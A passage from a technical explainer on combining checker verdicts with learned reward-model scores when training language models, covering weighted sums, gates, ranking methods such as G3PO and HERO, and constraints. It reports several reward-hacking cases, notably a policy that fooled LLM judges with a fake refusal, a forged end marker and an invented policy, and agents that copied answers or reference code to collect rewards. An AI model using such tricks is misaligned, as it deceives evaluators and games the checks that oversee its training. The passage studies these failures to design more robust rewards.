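A large enough weight on correctness can rule out such trades, but only if the learned score has a known range. Let B be the largest possible gap in learned score between two responses, and let δ be the smallest possible difference in verified reward. The response with the higher verified reward always wins if

a > B / (B + δ)

With learned scores from 0 to 1 and a 0/1 checker, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. If the checker instead returns the share of 20 tests passed, δ is 0.05, and a has to exceed 0.952 for one more passed test to outweigh the entire range of the learned score.

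Many reward models produce scores with no fixed range, so for any a below 1, a large enough gap in learned score outweighs the reward for a correct answer. A developer can measure the gaps in a sample of responses before training, but the policy will later write different responses, which the reward model may score much higher.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained policies using only the scores of a mathematics reward model, which had learned from problems with easily checked answers. When the policies trained on problems of that kind, accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose to about 80% and stayed there. When they trained on problems with answers that are hard to check, the average reward-model score climbed from below 5 to over 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero.

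Suppose a developer had seen gaps of at most 5 before training and chosen a = 0.9, which protects correct answers against gaps of up to 9. If a wrong response later scored 40 and a correct one 5, the gap would be 35, and a would have to exceed 0.972 to protect the correct answer.

Developers can limit the learned score again by clipping it, squashing it into a fixed range or standardizing it within each group. This restricts how much correctness the learned score can outweigh, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. It also doesn't help on prompts without a checker, where the learned score is the whole reward.

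### The covariance law

The exchange rate determines which trades raise the sum. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Yining Lu and Meng Jiang derive a rule for whether the next update will raise or lower a particular reward.

They consider an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η·R) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference and η = 1/β. For small η, differentiating the average of any reward r with respect to η gives

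change in average r ≈ η·Cov(r, R)

The covariance is taken over the policy's responses to one prompt, and the law then averages over prompts. A reward improves if the responses with high totals also tend to have high values of that reward. For the verified reward in a weighted sum,

Cov(v, R) = a·Var(v) + (1 − a)·Cov(v, p)

The first term is never negative. Correctness falls when correct responses have learned scores so much lower than those of incorrect responses that the second term outweighs the first.

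With a 0/1 checker, the formula leads back to the exchange rate. Let q be the share of correct responses, and let p̄₁ and p̄₀ be the average learned scores of correct and wrong responses. Then

Cov(v, R) = q(1 − q)·[a − (1 − a)(p̄₀ − p̄₁)]

Correctness improves on that prompt if a/(1 − a) is greater than p̄₀ − p̄₁. These averages depend on what the policy currently writes, so training can raise correctness at one point and lower it at another. Suppose a = 0.8, so a/(1 − a) = 4, and correct answers initially score 2 points higher than wrong ones. If the policy then learns a style that adds 7 points to wrong answers only, wrong answers lead by 5, which is more than 4, and the next update lowers correctness.

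Lu and Jiang also show that such a decline can continue indefinitely. If a prompt has only two likely responses and the worse one has the higher total reward, each update raises the worse response's log-odds by the same amount, so the policy eventually writes it almost every time.

### Interference without a reward model

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining rewards, along with their own. On mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness with 0/1 rules. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved.

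Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and in all 19 accuracy was the objective that got worse. With equal fixed weights, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 35.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% after training on accuracy alone. Its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 505. In a similar experiment on programming, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

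Reward-model error can't explain these results, because rules computed all these rewards. But the conciseness rule was unusual in that it rewarded any response shorter than the average of all training responses so far. Shorter responses lowered that average, so the threshold kept falling.

The results also varied by model. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum with fixed equal weights showed interference.

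The covariance law explained only some of the declines. In an instruction-following experiment, a rough measure of helpfulness declined, and its covariance with the total reward was negative on about 42% of prompts. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 36%, even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang say this mismatch arises because the law describes only one update at a time.

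That can't be the full explanation, since a long decline consists of single updates. Another possible reason is that the law treats each prompt separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. Prompts where every response is wrong have zero covariance for accuracy, but training on them can still make the policy write less, and it may then skip necessary steps on other prompts.

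Changing the weights helped somewhat. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, the accuracy objective ended up with 74% of the total weight, and final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. That is still well below the 53.5% from training on accuracy alone.

### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's words match the reference. To encourage good searching, Verma added points for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved text, and subtracted points for tool use, repeated queries and malformed commands. A program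 computed all five parts, and the agent received the extra points whether or not its answer was right.

At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made only about one search per question. It had probably learned that it could earn most of the extra points by searching once and copying an answer from the results. At step 1,302, its responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

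The repair was to make the extra points depend on correctness:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. A wrong answer with an F1 of 0 now gets no extra points for good search behavior. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 gets 31% of the extra points, and one with an F1 of 1 gets 73%. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

The evidence for the repair is weaker than it first appears. In a later comparison, a run with the plain sum did not collapse, although it performed worse than the gated version. A run on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 while the agent made far too many searches, so the extra rewards did some good. The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the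 6.9-point drop from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Policies that fool the judge

A learned reward can also be overoptimized. In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used one reward model as a gold standard in place of human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising during training, while the gold-standard score eventually started to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues later studied the same pattern in sums of several reward models.

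In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design at Meta with newer models. The gold standard was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three policies on the judges' scores, without a checker.

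Most policies trained with judges that scored immediately reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. By the end of training, their gold-standard scores had dropped sharply in every case. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem because the gold-standard scores kept rising too, but at least one of the policies had learned to fool both judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered this by reading the responses of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, citing a platform policy against such writing. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

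The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which chose this policy's creative writing over the baseline model's about 90% of the time. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The strategy still worked on the gold-standard judge when that judge's rewritten instructions described it.

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between the judges. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed with the gold standard slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Both tests used ordinary responses, not responses from a policy after 1,000 steps of optimization.

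In a weighted sum, a checker would limit the damage on problems with a known answer, because a refusal gets v = 0, but this might not be enough. If the judge gave a refusal 9 and an ordinary correct answer 5, the refusal would still earn the higher total reward for any a below 0.8.

### Adding a reward model to a working checker

Few published experiments compare a checker alone with the same checker plus a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model from the research institute Ai2, includes an early one. The developers trained the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and gave 10 points for a correct answer. In some runs, they added a general reward model's score. They tested both versions with six KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

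The checker alone did better on GSM8K than the checker combined with the reward model. Adding the reward model also made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. The developers advised, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM" (reward model).

The experiment covered only one dataset and one set of weights. It also may not show a model trading correctness for learned reward. To earn a higher total reward than a correct answer, a wrong answer would have needed a learned score more than 10 points higher, which is a large gap for many reward models. The result more likely came from noise among responses that were all correct or all wrong.

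Tao and colleagues later tested different weights for the two rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 mathematics problems, scoring its answers with a rule-based checker and a reward model built for mathematics. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Reward | Easily checked | HardVerify-Math |
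|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Sum, 0.1 on the checker | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 0.5 on the checker | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 0.9 on the checker | 55.9% | 60.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that naive addition destabilizes training, but their results support a milder conclusion, that the reward model added almost nothing. The best sum scored 0.4 points higher than the checker alone on both tests. The sum with the most weight on the checker did worst on the easily checked problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Both experiments measured mainly whether answers were right, so they provide little evidence about readability or tone, which are common reasons for adding a learned reward.

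### When the checker is wrong

So far we have assumed that the checker is reliable. If it rejects a correct answer, a policy trained on the checker alone gets no credit for that answer, while a policy trained on the sum still gets the learned score. The case for adding the rewards therefore depends partly on how often checkers make mistakes.

Tao and colleagues measured this on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems. The table adds two results on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi report.

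| Checker | Problems | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Best of three rule sets | HardVerify-Math | 31.6% | 0% |
| Strictest of three rule sets | HardVerify-Math | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward model, score of at least 1 | HardVerify-Math | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | HardVerify-Math | 37.6% | 18.1% |

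The reward model can recover most of the correct answers that the rules miss, but only by accepting nearly half of the wrong ones.

Wrong rejections may become more common as models improve. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because these models solve problems with more complicated answers. On the hardest of four training datasets, the checkers accepted only 78% of a strong model's correct answers.

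A learned score helps most when the checker rejects a whole group of responses, because the ranking then depends only on that score. Tao and colleagues tested how well their reward model ranked responses in groups where the checker had accepted some and rejected others. In the median group, an accepted response had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a rejected one. In about 14% of groups, the scores were little better than guessing.

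In other groups, the learned score can make up for only part of the checker's error. With a = 0.8 and learned scores from 0 to 1, a wrongly rejected answer gets at most 0.2, while any accepted answer gets at least 0.8. Lowering a narrows this difference, but it helps wrong answers with high learned scores just as much, because a correct answer in an unusual format and a persuasive wrong answer both have v = 0 and a high p.

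Checker errors also lower the price of correctness. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average verified reward of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

instead of by 1. The average exchange rate then falls from a/(1 − a) to J·a/(1 − a). For the best rule set on HardVerify-Math, J is 0.684, so with a = 0.8 the rate drops from 4 to about 2.7. A developer who adds a learned score because the checker is unreliable therefore needs a larger a to keep the intended balance.

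Leaving a checker's wrong rejections uncorrected may be less risky than relying on a language-model judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Another study found that correcting a checker's wrong rejections raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. By contrast, a policy trained with a language-model judge learned to win approval with a generic opening, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Some models tolerate reward errors poorly, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions.

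Developers can fix the checker instead of adding a preference score. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, comparing each with the reference answer. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and added about 26% to training time. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a similar gain of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks from replacing a standard rule-based checker with model-based ones.

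These model-based checkers are learned too, and policies can exploit them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small model to recognize more of the correct answers that the rules had missed, which raised its success rate from 49% to 62%. But during reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool the improved checker, and the policy's best accuracy was only 55.6%. Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and a policy trained on one showed no sign of reward hacking.

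## Ranking correctness first: gates, strict orders and worst-case scores

With a weighted sum, a wrong response can beat a correct one if its learned score is sufficiently higher. Developers can prevent this by combining the learned and verified scores nonlinearly, but the available rules differ considerably in how they treat wrong responses and correct responses with low learned scores.

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one prompt, and a 0/1 checker scores them. Two are correct, with learned scores of 0.7 and 0.2, and two are wrong, with learned scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The table shows the advantages GRPO would compute under four rules.

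| Reward | Correct, p = 0.7 | Correct, p = 0.2 | Wrong, p = 0.9 | Wrong, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.2v + 0.8p | +1.07 | −0.71 | +0.89 | −1.25 |
| Product, v·p | +1.66 | −0.09 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Gated bonus, v + v·p | +1.31 | +0.64 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Bounded bonus, p + v − 1 | +1.33 | +0.35 | −0.25 | −1.43 |

The sum puts little weight on correctness, so it reinforces a wrong program and discourages a correct one. The other three rules rank both correct programs above both wrong ones.

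### Multiplying by the verdict

The simplest gate multiplies the learned score by the checker's verdict, so a wrong response gets 0 however high its learned score. But in the table, the correct program with a learned score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, slightly below the group's mean of 0.225, so training makes that program less likely. A correct response with a learned score of 0 would get the same reward as a wrong one.

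Adding the verdict back in solves this:

R = v + v·p

If p is never negative, every correct response now gets at least 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Verma's fix for the search agent and the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments both follow this pattern. So does *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge descriptions of emotions and rewards it for locating an error only if its overall judgment is right.

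Engineers were using gates with graded scores long before language models. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, describe a method they had used since 1990 to plan the movements of industrial robots. Each objective has a priority and a threshold, and lower-priority objectives add nothing to the sum until all the higher-priority ones have passed their thresholds. With the share of tests passed as the first priority and a threshold c, the rule is

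R = a·v + (1 − a)·p if v ≥ c, and a·v otherwise

With a = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the programs A, B and C from the first section get rewards of 0.44, 0.06 and 0.55. C scores highest, although no weighted sum could rank it first. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. For a program with C's learned score of 0.55, going from nine to ten passed tests out of 20 raises the reward from 0.135 to 0.535, while passing an eleventh adds only 0.015.

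In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a gate on programming tasks. They trained a reward model to score, from 0 to 1, the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. To make the training pairs, a language model improved some samples of reasoning and planted flaws in others. The policy received one point for correct format and, if its program passed every test, another point plus the reasoning score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 58.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained without the reasoning score and 50.4% before training.

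The researchers also tried removing the gate, so that every program received its reasoning score. In a 500-step run, that score rose to almost 1 within the first 50 steps, while performance on new problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, worked better than the plain sum but worse than the strict gate.

Fan and colleagues explain that without a strict gate, the policy can raise its reasoning score while its code still fails. But a wrong program could at best tie with a correct one in the same format, because the reasoning score never exceeded 1 and passing the tests was worth a full point. The damage therefore more likely came from groups in which every program failed. In those groups, the policy still trains on the reasoning score under the plain sum but not under the gate.

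### Rewarding the weaker score

Another option is to give each response the lower of its two scores:

R = min(v, p)

In the earlier example, C gets 0.55, while A and B get 0.2 each. But with a 0/1 checker and learned scores from 0 to 1, the minimum equals the product. Wrong responses get 0 and correct ones get p, so a correct response with a low learned score can again fall below the group's mean.

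Weights can remove this weakness. Training can use the negative of the weighted Chebyshev distance from the ideal point (1, 1) as the reward:

R = −max{ w₁(1 − v), w₂(1 − p) }

With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, every wrong response gets −2, and a correct one gets p − 1, which is between −1 and 0. Any w₁ larger than w₂ puts every correct response above every wrong one by at least w₁ − w₂.

Taking the minimum can also hide differences in a graded checker's results. Suppose three programs pass 50%, 90% and 100% of their tests, and all have a learned score of 0.3. The minimum of the two scores is 0.3 for each program, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0, and the policy learns nothing from the difference in their test results. Operations researchers usually break such ties by adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum. The training results for Chebyshev distances described earlier came from small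 simulated environments, so they are weak evidence of how well the minimum would work for a language model.

### A soft "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a less strict rule from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good in some respect if people would prefer it to a chosen baseline response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good in that respect is σ(r − b), where r is the response's learned score and b is the baseline's.

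Their goal is a policy that favors responses in proportion to the chance that they are good:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·P(good)^(1/β)

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), so the two match if R = log P(good). If a response has to be good in several respects and the judgments are independent, the probabilities multiply. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

R = log σ(r₁ − b₁) + log σ(r₂ − b₂)

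Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores, measured from the baselines, both sum to 4.39, so ordinary addition ranks them equally. But the first has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the second about 45%. With β = 1, the new reward therefore raises the odds of the first response over the second by a factor of 1.8.

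The formula also reduces the incentive to raise an already high score. Raising a response's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds by about 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. That difference in chance may be mostly reward-model error, so ignoring it should make overoptimization less likely.

Wang and colleagues used the rule to make a small PaLM 2 model both helpful and harmless, and compared it with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed rewards produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, at every distance from the starting model. They also did better when used to pick the response with the highest combined reward from up to 191 samples of the unchanged model, so the advantage doesn't depend on how well reinforcement learning optimizes the reward.

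The rule works as an "and" only near the baseline or above it. For scores far below the baseline, log σ(r − b) is almost equal to r − b, so two poor scores trade off as in a plain sum. Far above the baseline, the curve is nearly flat, so higher scores add almost nothing to the reward. The baseline therefore has to suit each prompt. Using 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw scores. The independence assumption can also fail, for example when a single misunderstanding makes a response both wrong and confusing.

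### Bonuses too small to overturn the verdict

A gate doesn't distinguish between wrong responses, although some are much closer to correct than others. A bounded bonus ranks them too, without letting them overtake correct ones. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, used such a bonus in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024):

R = σ(0.5·r) + (v − 1)

The S-shaped function σ maps the reward model's score r to a value between 0 and 1. Correct responses therefore get a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong ones get a reward between −1 and 0.

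This is still a weighted sum, but of a transformed score whose range is narrow enough for correct responses always to come first.

The margin between correct and wrong responses can be very small. A correct response with a score of −6 gets a reward of 0.05, and a wrong one with a score of 6 gets −0.05, so GRPO would treat them almost alike. Replacing v − 1 with 2(v − 1) would guarantee a gap of at least 1. The bonus also flattens out at high scores, where raising r from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.01.

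### G3PO: ranks instead of rewards

A lexicographic order needs no weights. It compares responses by verdict first and uses the learned score only to break ties. Pronesti and colleagues, at IBM and two universities, turned this order into a training method called G3PO. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of G responses and give each one a verified and a learned score.
2. Sort the group by verified score, and sort responses with equal verified scores by learned score.
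3. If several responses tie on both scores, give each of them the average of their ranks.
4. Convert each rank into an advantage: 2 − (rank − 1)·4/(G − 1).

The best response gets +2 and the worst −2, unless there is a tie. The four programs in the table above would get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2.

G3PO also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where separate normalization put a wrong response first. The one correct response had a learned score of 0.50, and the wrong ones had 0.54, 0.52 and 0.52. With G3PO, their advantages are +2, +0.67, −1.33 and −1.33, in the same order. But the best wrong response still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. In a group of eight with one correct response and no ties, three of the seven wrong responses get positive advantages.

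In any group with both correct and wrong responses, the correct ones rank G/2 places better on average, however many there are. This gives them a lead of 2G/(G − 1) in mean advantage, or 2.29 for a group of eight. Correctness and advantage therefore have a positive covariance, so by Lu and Jiang's covariance law, the idealized update raises correctness on that prompt. This guarantee doesn't cover the side effects of training on other prompts.

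The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with groups of eight, using a process reward model for the learned reward. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, checker only | 37.4% |
| GRPO, learned reward only | 36.4% |
| GRPO, sum with 0.2 on the checker | 36.0% |
| GRPO, sum with 0.5 on the checker | 37.5% |
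| GRPO, sum with 0.8 on the checker | 39.5% |
| GDPO | 37.6% |
| Ranks, checker only | 36.0% |
| Ranks, learned reward only | 37.1% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

G3PO beat the best weighted sum on every benchmark, by 1.5 to 4.2 points. By Pronesti and colleagues' own condition for weighted sums, any checker weight above 0.5 puts every correct response above every wrong one when learned scores range from 0 to 1. The sum with a weight of 0.8 therefore ranks each group exactly as G3PO does, but the resulting model was 2.6 points less accurate. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the benefit comes from strictly putting the checker first.

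The gain must come from something other than the order, and it may come from the size of the advantages. Neighboring ranks in a group of eight get advantages 0.57 apart even if their learned scores are almost equal, so the learned reward has much more influence among correct responses than under the sum. G3PO also limits the advantage of a lone correct response to 2. Its updates never exceeded twice the median size, whereas GRPO's did on 7% of steps. The gain could also be due to chance, because the mathematics results come from a single random seed.

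G3PO also did better than GRPO with a checker alone on medical questions (65.2% against 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%). The medical model also led on open-ended questions, scoring 48.1% to GRPO's 45.4% when Claude Opus 5 graded the answers by expert criteria. However, the researchers compared G3PO with weighted sums and GDPO only in mathematics, and all the policies they trained had 7 billion parameters.

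### HERO: small differences within each verdict

HERO, which Tao and colleagues at Meta presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also ranks by verdict first but preserves the relative sizes of the gaps in learned score. It separates the responses to a prompt into those the checker accepted and those it rejected. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With s for the rescaled score, the reward is

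R = 1 − β + 2β·s for accepted responses
R = −α + 2α·s for rejected responses

(Here β is a range, not the strength of the KL penalty.) With α and β both at 0.05, accepted responses get between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get between −0.05 and 0.05. The correct programs in the table above would get 1.05 and 0.95, and the wrong ones 0.05 and −0.05. Accepted responses always score higher than rejected ones if α + β is less than 1.

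HERO then multiplies the reward by a weight for the whole prompt, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)·σ(k(spread − average spread))

The idea is that widely varying scores indicate a difficult and informative prompt. As written, the formula would have almost no effect under GRPO, because GRPO's division cancels any factor that a whole group shares. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", so perhaps their code applied the weight after the division. They report that the reweighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. The second gain is about 10 of the benchmark's 250 problems, each answered once.

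The researchers trained the same Qwen3 model as in their tests of weighted sums, using problems that were easy to check, hard to check or a mixture. Each cell below gives accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks, followed by accuracy on two hard-to-check ones, which GPT-4o graded.

| Training problems | Checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 58.3% / 57.1% | 56.4% / 54.6% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
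| Hard to check | 47.4% / 54.2% | 55.1% / 53.7% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Mixed | 56.1% / 58.9% | 55.1% / 54.0% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO also beat the three weighted sums described earlier. The best of them reached 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with HERO's 62.0% and 73.2%. But the sums apparently didn't bound the reward model's scores, so the comparison doesn't show how well a sum with bounded scores would have done.

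A better checker could have provided part of the gain. When a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced the rules for judging answers, training on easily checked problems gave 62.5% on the hard-to-check benchmarks. That score accounts for more than half of the improvement from 57.1% to HERO's 66.3%. The result on HardVerify-Math also didn't carry over to a second model, OctoThinker-8B, when it was trained on easily checked problems. HERO scored 28.4% and the checker alone scored 31.6%, although HERO still had the higher average across the two hard-to-check benchmarks. A reward model about ten times as large made little difference to the Qwen3 results.

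### When few responses pass

With a hard gate, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, and on very hard problems that is nearly every group. Verma therefore recommends starting with supervised training on examples, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and adding a gate only once the policy exploits the combined reward.

A checker that occasionally accepts a wrong response can do more harm than one that gives no signal. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. When it couldn't write a correct program, these copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward. If a checker accepts one response out of 16, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. The developers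 switched to a stronger starting model and made the checks stricter.

Scoring failed responses with a reward model would provide a signal, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, training worked better when failed programs earned no learned reward. Tao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics:

| Where the learned score counts | Easily checked | HardVerify-Math |
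|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Among accepted responses | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Among rejected responses | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Among both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The difference may come from what the two reward models measured. Tao and colleagues' model had learned to recognize correct solutions, so a higher score on a rejected response may have meant it was closer to being right. Fan and colleagues' model judged the reasoning, not the program, and it picked the better explanation in only 62.6% of the 219 pairs in a hard test. If this explanation is right, a learned score for readability or tone should count only for responses that pass a correctness gate, because making a wrong answer more readable doesn't bring it closer to being correct.

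### When the verdict is wrong

Putting correctness first means putting the checker's verdict first. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that G3PO passes on every checker error in full, whereas a weighted sum lets the learned score partly compensate. Huang and colleagues found that three rule-based checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general reasoning questions. On such questions, a strict order would rank about half of the correct answers below every answer the checker accepted.

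How much this penalizes a wrongly rejected answer depends on the rest of the group. If G3PO's checker accepts four of eight responses, the best advantage a rejected one can get is −0.29. If it accepts only one, a rejected response with the highest learned score gets +1.43. In both cases, a gate would give the wrongly rejected answer the same low reward as the wrong answers.

A developer could adapt Wang and colleagues' formula as a compromise, although they tested it only with learned rewards. The developer would replace the checker's 0/1 verdict with the probability that a response is correct given that verdict, then add the log of this probability to the log of the reward model's probability that the response is good. Suppose half of all responses are correct and the checker performs like the best rule set on HardVerify-Math, which rejected 31.6% of correct answers and accepted no wrong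 ones. A rejected response would still have a 24% chance of being correct. It would outrank an accepted one only if its probability of being good, according to the reward model, were more than about 4.2 times as high. With a perfect checker, a rejected response would have no chance of being correct and could never outrank an accepted one, so the rule would become a hard gate.

### When every verdict is the same

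If the checker accepts every response in a group, the learned score alone determines the update under all the correctness-first rules described here. Fan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a policy trained on the checker alone would learn nothing from such a group. It is an advantage only while the learned score is accurate, and such groups become more common as the policy improves, as they do with a weighted sum.

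G3PO spreads the advantages in such a group from +2 to −2, even if the learned scores differ only by noise. HERO has a similar problem despite its narrow range, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges a spread of 0.1 to full size. Leaving out the division would keep the learned score's influence small in HERO, but not in G3PO, whose ranks have the same spacing in every group.

Pronesti and colleagues compared G3PO with the unweighted sum on the MATH dataset, first at the usual training length and then at three times that length.

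| Method | Length of training | Accuracy | Learned score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum | Three times | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the sum and by 0.5 points with G3PO, while the learned score and response length rose with both. The researchers attribute G3PO's smaller drop to its order, which never ranks a wrong response above a correct one. But with learned scores from 0 to 1, a wrong response could at best tie with a correct one under the unweighted sum too. The policy is more likely to have learned to inflate its score from groups in which all responses got the same verdict. Some of the longer responses may also have reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

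Developers can avoid many of these groups by choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. For Qwen2.5-Math, they kept only problems on which two to five of eight sampled responses were correct. But as the policy improves, it will start to answer some of those problems correctly every time, so developers would have to repeat the selection during training.

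## Thresholds instead of weights: constraints and their multipliers

A developer may know that 95% of answers have to be correct without knowing which weight would achieve it. Constrained training lets the developer state the requirement directly:

maximize average p subject to average v ≥ c

The constraint threshold c is the lowest acceptable average for the verified reward v. The best policy is the one with the highest average learned reward p among those that meet this threshold. This is the epsilon-constraint method from operations research, applied to a policy's average rewards instead of to single options. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem a constrained Markov decision process. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, where one sets the goal and the others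 restrict the policies.

### How feedback finds the weight

The usual solution adds the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = average p + λ·(average v − c)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and the multiplier λ to minimize it. If the policy misses the threshold, the term in parentheses is negative, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy meets the threshold, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the average learned reward. The policy with the highest worst-case L therefore solves the constrained problem.

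The derivative of L with respect to λ is average v − c, so a gradient step that lowers L is

λ ← max(0, λ − η·(average v − c))

where η is the step size. With c = 0.95 and η = 0.1, a batch with 90% correct answers raises the multiplier by 0.005, and a batch with 97% correct answers lowers it by 0.002.

Between two of these updates, λ is a fixed number and the policy trains on the reward p + λv. (The term −λc is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) This is a weighted sum in which the verified reward has a weight of

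a = λ / (1 + λ)

At any given moment, then, constrained training still uses a weighted sum. But the developer specifies a level of behavior instead of a weight, and training adjusts the weight using feedback from the checker.

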